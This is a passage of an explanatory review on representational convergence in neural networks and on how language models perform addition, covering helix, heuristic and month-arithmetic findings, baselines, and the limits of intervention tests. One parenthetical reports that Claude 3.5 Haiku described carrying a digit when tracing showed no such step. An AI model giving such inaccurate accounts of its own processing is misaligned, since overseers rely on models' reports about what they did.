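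Whether more capable language models agree more with the vision model also depends on k. With a million items, they did when k was 1 percent of the items, but not when k was 10. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 items. Agreement with DINOv2 levelled off when they measured capability by tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge or logic, but the earlier trend partly continued when they used two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

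A defender of the hypothesis could say that vision and language models disagree on close neighbours because short captions leave out details a vision model uses. Koepke and colleagues tested this with generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. One global measure is the correlation between two models' lists of distances. By that measure, agreement between vision and language models with longer captions reached 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision models. By CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad differences between items, it reached 83 to 92 percent. Even 500 words leave out much of a picture, so missing information could still explain part of the gap.

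Another experiment by Koepke and colleagues is weaker evidence against the hypothesis. The neighbour scores fell when they added several captions per picture, or several pictures per caption. A picture's nearest neighbour may then be another picture with the same caption, while that caption's nearest neighbour describes neither picture. The researchers treat this mismatch as a flaw in the measure.

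Phillip Isola, the original paper's senior author, defended the hypothesis in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), before either critique appeared. He said that science looks for universals, and that what models have in common explains more than their differences do. In the same article, Alexei Efros objected that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. Efros had advised three of the original paper's four authors and later co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*.

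Isola's defence is a good reason to study what the models share, but it doesn't show how much they share. The measurements support a narrower claim than the original. Capable vision and language models sort things into similar broad groups, and up to a point, the groups become more similar as the models improve.

### Relations between items, or reality?

Philosophical critics accept much of the measured agreement but reject the conclusion about reality. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the mathematics supports only a relational reading. The measures compare how each model relates items to one another, and the end point that Huh and colleagues derive is a statistic about which observations occur together. Neither requires an ideal form behind the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein, the paper proposes that words and pictures go together because people use them together,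 so models may be converging on current human practice, which can change.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related problem of what a representation is about. Suppose a unit is active for dogs and also for foxes at dusk. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "dog or fox at dusk". Measures based on correlation can't distinguish these cases, even if a second model has a unit that behaves identically.

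Huh and colleagues could accept most of this, because they define "reality" as a probability distribution over events. Their equation shows that pictures and text can lead to the same similarities if both record the same events. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so the agreement could come from the events or from those choices, and the similarity scores would be the same either way.

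### Why the same representation can come from different algorithms

Even if two models agreed on every neighbour and every distance, they could still run different algorithms, as could the vision models that share dimensions. The two adding machines, one that carries digits and one that counts up, finish every problem with the same sum in the register. If we compared their registers as we compare layers, CKA and the neighbour score would both be 1.

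A layer's representation doesn't determine what the network computes from it, either. Two networks can have identical hidden layers of two units, h₁ and h₂, and still compute different functions if one outputs h₁ + h₂ and the other outputs h₁ − h₂.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that simple linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations, and different functions with similar ones. The hidden activity is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. If Q does more than rotate or reflect the hidden activity, it can change which items have similar representations. Braun and colleagues found weights for which the hidden representations of a set of items formed the outline of an elephant, while the network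 still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

If a linear network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, the data and the task completely determine the similarities between items in its hidden layer. Networks that must tolerate random changes to their weights also need representations that reflect the task. Similar representations may therefore show that two networks learned related tasks and that both were under the same pressure towards small weights or robustness.

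*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that two representations similar enough to allow the same reconstruction of the input are also equally useful for any task derived from that input. This result covers what a later stage could read from a layer, but not how the network produced the layer or what it does with it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) addresses algorithms more directly, using the similarity of two models' representations to derive a limit on how much their mechanisms can differ. However, it assumes that those representations summarise the circuits in question, and a score for the best-matching pair of layers among hundreds doesn't meet that condition. To show that two models use the same algorithm, researchers would have to match the intermediate steps and check that changing a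 step has the same effect in both.

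## Addition in language models: applying the lessons from neuroscience to one claim

Researchers have begun to trace the intermediate steps of addition in large language models, and one claim is that these models use the clock, the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues described in small networks trained on modular addition. If so, networks trained on a single kind of sum and networks trained on enormous amounts of text learn the same algorithm.

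### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three language models all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98 percent. The researchers then approximated each model's activity for a number a by a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

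cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity is a straight line. Each cosine and sine form a circle that the numbers go around once every T steps, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix. The positions on the circles for 36 + 59 are:

| Period T | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 59 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 59 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 5 | 95 |

Like the clock's several frequencies, the smaller circles help separate neighbours such as 94 and 95, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle. The line separates numbers such as 95 and 195, which share the same position on every circle. But the line alone would be a poor way to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20 percent of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more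 than 80 percent of them right.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a problem such as 20 + 59, replaced its activity for 20 with its activity for 36, and measured how much the score for 95, the sum of 36 and 59, rose. In the most effective layer, it rose by 8.34. The rise was 7.21 when they inserted only the nine-term helix approximation of the activity for 36, 6.13 with the nine main directions of activity, and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work.

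Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into an answer. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect, but have not shown, that this step uses the same identities as the clock, which would make the method trigonometric.

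### Heuristics and parallel pathways

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had reached a very different conclusion about some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to answer most problems. The researchers compared each neuron's activity with a list of simple patterns, and 91 percent of these neurons matched at least one.

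One neuron, for example, raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even. Each contributes a little to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", and they consider periodic features only part of the mechanism.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways. One works with rough sizes and arrives at a sum near 92. The other has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and this activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95. The same 6-and-9 feature was active when the model completed a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the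 researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. (Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. The tracing found no such step.)

These accounts overlap. By standard Fourier analysis, any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a mixture of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, so a model that looks up last digits in a table will also contain circles. Rough sizes correspond to the line and the circle of period 100. The accounts disagree about whether the model gets from two last digits to a third by adding angles or by looking up the answer. Stander and colleagues had the same problem with the networks that combine shuffles, where most of the evidence for multiplying matrices also fit a set of stored answers.

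### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. Language models represent the months on a circle, so a model with a clock algorithm might instead move halfway around the circle.

The main evidence comes from moving activity between problems. When the researchers took the relevant part of the activity in layer 18 from "six months after August" and inserted it into an unrelated addition problem, the model usually answered 14 or 114. Across all the month questions, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time after such insertions. The extra 100 makes sense if the activity consists of circles whose periods all divide 100. Inserting activity from 6 + 8 into a month question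 likewise made the model answer "February". The researchers could not reliably detect the circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in layer 18. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. When the researchers instead silenced all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy was 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

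In Llama, each neuron multiplies two signals. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal from each number. For example, in questions about the time of day, one neuron multiplies a signal for starting hours divisible by 5 with a signal for waits of 1, 6, 11 and so on. This product could be an entry in a lookup table or part of a trigonometric formula. But a table with one neuron per entry would need 25 neurons for period 5 alone, and the 28 neurons have to cover six periods. Neurons with the same period write in different directions on the circle, and their outputs add up to an arrow that points to the answer. That looks more like adding angles than like a lookup table, though it doesn't show which formula the neurons implement. The evidence is less clear for ordinary addition, because both signals of every neuron depend on both numbers.

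### Seven questions for the claim

Disputes in the earlier cases suggest seven questions to ask about this evidence.

The argument over clocks, pizzas and cosets was largely about levels of description, so we should ask at which level language models are supposed to be the same. The evidence that they are the same is strongest at the level of representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer the clock algorithm in all three models mainly because activity at the last token fits a helix for a + b. This fit shows the format of the answer but not how the model computed it, since the pizza algorithm also ends with waves in a + b.

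The evidence better supports a coarser claim, that models work out the last digit and the rough size of a sum separately and then combine them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports a related finding, that Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 have separate pathways for different digit positions. The coarser claim rules out alternatives such as adding along a line or storing every sum separately, but it doesn't specify any trigonometry.

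The sweep of 11,000 path-integrating networks raises the question of how many models and settings researchers tried here, and how many failed. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in three models, on numbers below 100. Their insertion experiments used only problems that the models got right, which excluded about a fifth of GPT-J's. Even so, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two. On other tasks with a single number, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the main directions of activity in three of five cases. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and say that they can't assume its mechanism exists in others.

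Studies of how models represent numbers cover more models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and called the periodic structure almost perfectly universal. But *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) had already reported an exception, OLMo 2 32B. Štefánik and colleagues did not test that model because hardware limits led them to leave out models with more than 30 billion parameters. More generally, Trott points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like.

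### Tokenisers, number bases and chance

In the grid-cell dispute, the lattices depended on the target code, so we should also ask whether the structure in language models disappears when something other than the task changes. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained transformers with 300 million parameters to add, starting from random weights. They then checked whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from the model's representation of it:

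| Training problems | Remainders the classifier could read |
|---|---|
| Up to nine digits, in three-digit tokens | After division by 2, 5 and 10 |
| Up to three digits, one token per number | None |
| Six digits in base 15 | After division by 3, 5 and 15 |
| Six digits in base 16 | None |

Fu and colleagues explain the first two rows by how the tokeniser splits numbers. To add 123,456 and 700,800, the model has to output 824 and 256 as separate tokens. The last token is 456 + 800 with the thousand removed, which is addition modulo 1,000. When every number and every sum fits in a single token, the model never has to remove a thousand. In that setting, the results depended on the random seed and the optimiser. With one optimiser, one run learned to solve new problems and another with a different seed never did.

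The tokeniser therefore plays a similar role to the target code for grid cells. Addition is the same operation in every base and with every tokeniser, but the number format helps determine which circles a model learns, if any.

For models trained on text, architecture mattered too. Transformers and two newer recurrent designs learned representations from which a classifier could read remainders. An LSTM trained on the same text did so only after Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which pass each layer's input on to the next. A model's earlier training can also matter more than its current task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 36.3 percent of month questions with sums up to 96. Further training on these questions sharpened its existing base-ten circles, even though a year has twelve months.

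By shuffling the captions, Gröger and colleagues showed that raw similarity scores had misled researchers about the Platonic representation hypothesis. Any claim about shared structure therefore needs a comparison with the score expected by chance. A common sign that language models represent numbers on circles is a set of peaks, at periods 2, 5 and 10, in the frequency spectrum of their number representations. Fu and colleagues found these peaks in every system they examined, and even in simple counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involve no model.

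The peaks also say little about whether a model can use the remainders. Suppose one unit represents the numbers from 0 to 9, and its activity rises by 1 for odd numbers and by a further amount B for each completed pair:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| B = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

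In both rows, the average for odd numbers is 1 higher than the average for even numbers, so the peak at period 2 is equally strong. A threshold of 0.5 separates odd from even perfectly in the first row, but no threshold classifies more than six of the ten numbers correctly in the second. Fu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their experiments, the LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but the classifier did no better than chance at predicting last digits from the LSTM.

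This weakens one of the most impressive results for universality. Štefánik and colleagues found that their eight models all had the same 63 strongest frequencies for number tokens. Two random selections of 63 from the roughly 500 possible frequencies would share only about eight. They also compared number tokens with random word pieces, which agreed less. But neither baseline accounts for the periodic spectrum of the training text. A better baseline would be a model trained on text in which each number is replaced with a random one, while keeping how often each number appears the same. Fu and colleagues trained such a model, and it had nearly the same spectrum as the original, though the classifier could no longer read remainders from the model.

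The baselines for the helix are better. A polynomial with as many terms and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers both did much worse. Because Kantamneni and Tegmark measured the effect on GPT-J's answers, a periodic pattern that the model doesn't use would not have scored well.

### Removing the structure

Researchers disagreed about whether path-integrating networks use their grid cells, and tested this by removing the cells. Similar tests in several language models show that removing the structure harms addition. In GPT-J, deleting the helix directions from a layer did about as much damage as deleting the layer's entire activity. In Llama, removing 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 percent. When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons for one heuristic at a time, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by 29 percentage points on average, more than on other problems. Silencing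 neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem did far more damage than silencing equally many neurons from unrelated heuristics.

So the periodic structure and the heuristic neurons both matter. But this doesn't show how the models add, because both accounts predict damage. Changing the structure in a controlled way is more informative, but the evidence from doing so is incomplete. To steer Llama's answers to month questions, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire's summary of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the resulting story "compelling, but incomplete". A test from the small networks might also help. Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle and checked whether errors depended on a − b, which distinguished the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm.

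Even perfect results in such experiments may be consistent with more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

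Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical operations that matched the units' activity, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement each one. They tested each match by intervention, checking whether changing the network's activity had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

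The larger totals exaggerate the problem, since many of these explanations differ only in which units they assign to an operation. More worryingly, two different algorithms passed the same intervention test in the same network. Feucht and colleagues used such a test to find where Llama combines a month with a number. A high score on it can't rule out algorithms they did not try, though they also have other evidence, such as the effect of silencing the 28 neurons.

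Nobody knows whether language models allow as many explanations. The median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. It fell when networks had to compute several logical functions at once, at least up to four, which fits the idea behind contravariance. Language models are vastly larger than these networks, which might allow more explanations, but they also do vastly more, which might allow fewer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to larger models, but think that anyone who believes it disappears at scale should show why. They found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

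### Shared origins and predictions

Efros objected that the pictures and captions behind the Platonic representation hypothesis contain very similar information by design. Language models are mostly not independent of one another either. The eight models that Štefánik and colleagues studied come from three families, all have a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, and all were trained mainly on English text. They are therefore much weaker evidence than eight unrelated systems would be. In GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, every number below 100 is also a single token.

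Fu and colleagues compare the shared structure to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits under similar pressures. The best support for this comparison is that models trained only on long sums and models trained on ordinary text both learn the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, despite having no training examples in common. However, both kinds of model use base ten and the same kind of three-digit token, and the experiments with other bases and single tokens suggest that these shared features account for much of the agreement.

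One eLife reviewer complained that modellers could adjust their parameters until grid cells appeared, so it also matters whether researchers predicted a result before seeing it. For the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 after looking at GPT-J's spectrum, and added 100 partly because people count in base ten. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed the numbers from 0 to 360 but not when they included 361, though later interventions showed that the period-2 circle matters. Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 frequencies because that was the largest number on which all their models agreed, so the perfect agreement is partly a result of that choice.

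Other results come closer to real predictions. Feucht and colleagues found the directions of the circles using only ordinary addition problems, then used those directions to change Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This should not have worked if the circles were a by-product of the addition prompts. The small networks had also suggested that a language model would add months on a circle of twelve, but that prediction was wrong for Llama.

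An explanation of how a model adds can also predict its errors. More than 70 percent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, usually too low. If the model were dropping a carry, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they aren't. They instead attribute the errors to the step that converts the helix into an answer, because numbers 10 apart have the same position on three of the four circles. This explanation fits the helix, but they arrived at it after seeing the errors.

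### Where the analogy with neuroscience fails

Researchers can record and alter every unit of an open language model. Yamins and colleagues could only compare their networks with recordings from a small sample of sites. Feucht and colleagues could search all the neurons in a layer, silence 28 of them and rerun every problem. The gaps in what we know about addition in Llama therefore come from the difficulty of interpreting the measurements, and more recordings would not fill them. (Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's tracing. The tracing also relies on features from an extra network, and the features that sparse autoencoders find depend partly on their seed.)

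Researchers who study addition in language models also don't need to match a brain. A correct account of how Llama adds is a success even if no other model adds that way, whereas a grid-cell model can be perfectly understood and still be wrong about rats. Features that would make a brain model implausible, such as negative activity, are not a problem here. Researchers also know how a language model was trained, so they don't have to infer its task from a resemblance, as they would for a brain. But the model was trained to predict text, most of which has nothing to do with arithmetic, so "the task" is a less precise cause than it was for networks trained only on path integration.

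Neuroscientists train small networks by the thousand, while developers rarely repeat the training of a large language model. There is only one Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody knows whether a second run with another seed would also produce a model that does most of its addition in a few dozen neurons in one layer. One of Fu and colleagues' small models learned to add with some seeds but not with others. Repeated training runs of medium-sized models, with different seeds and tokenisers, would show how much of Llama's method is particular to one run.
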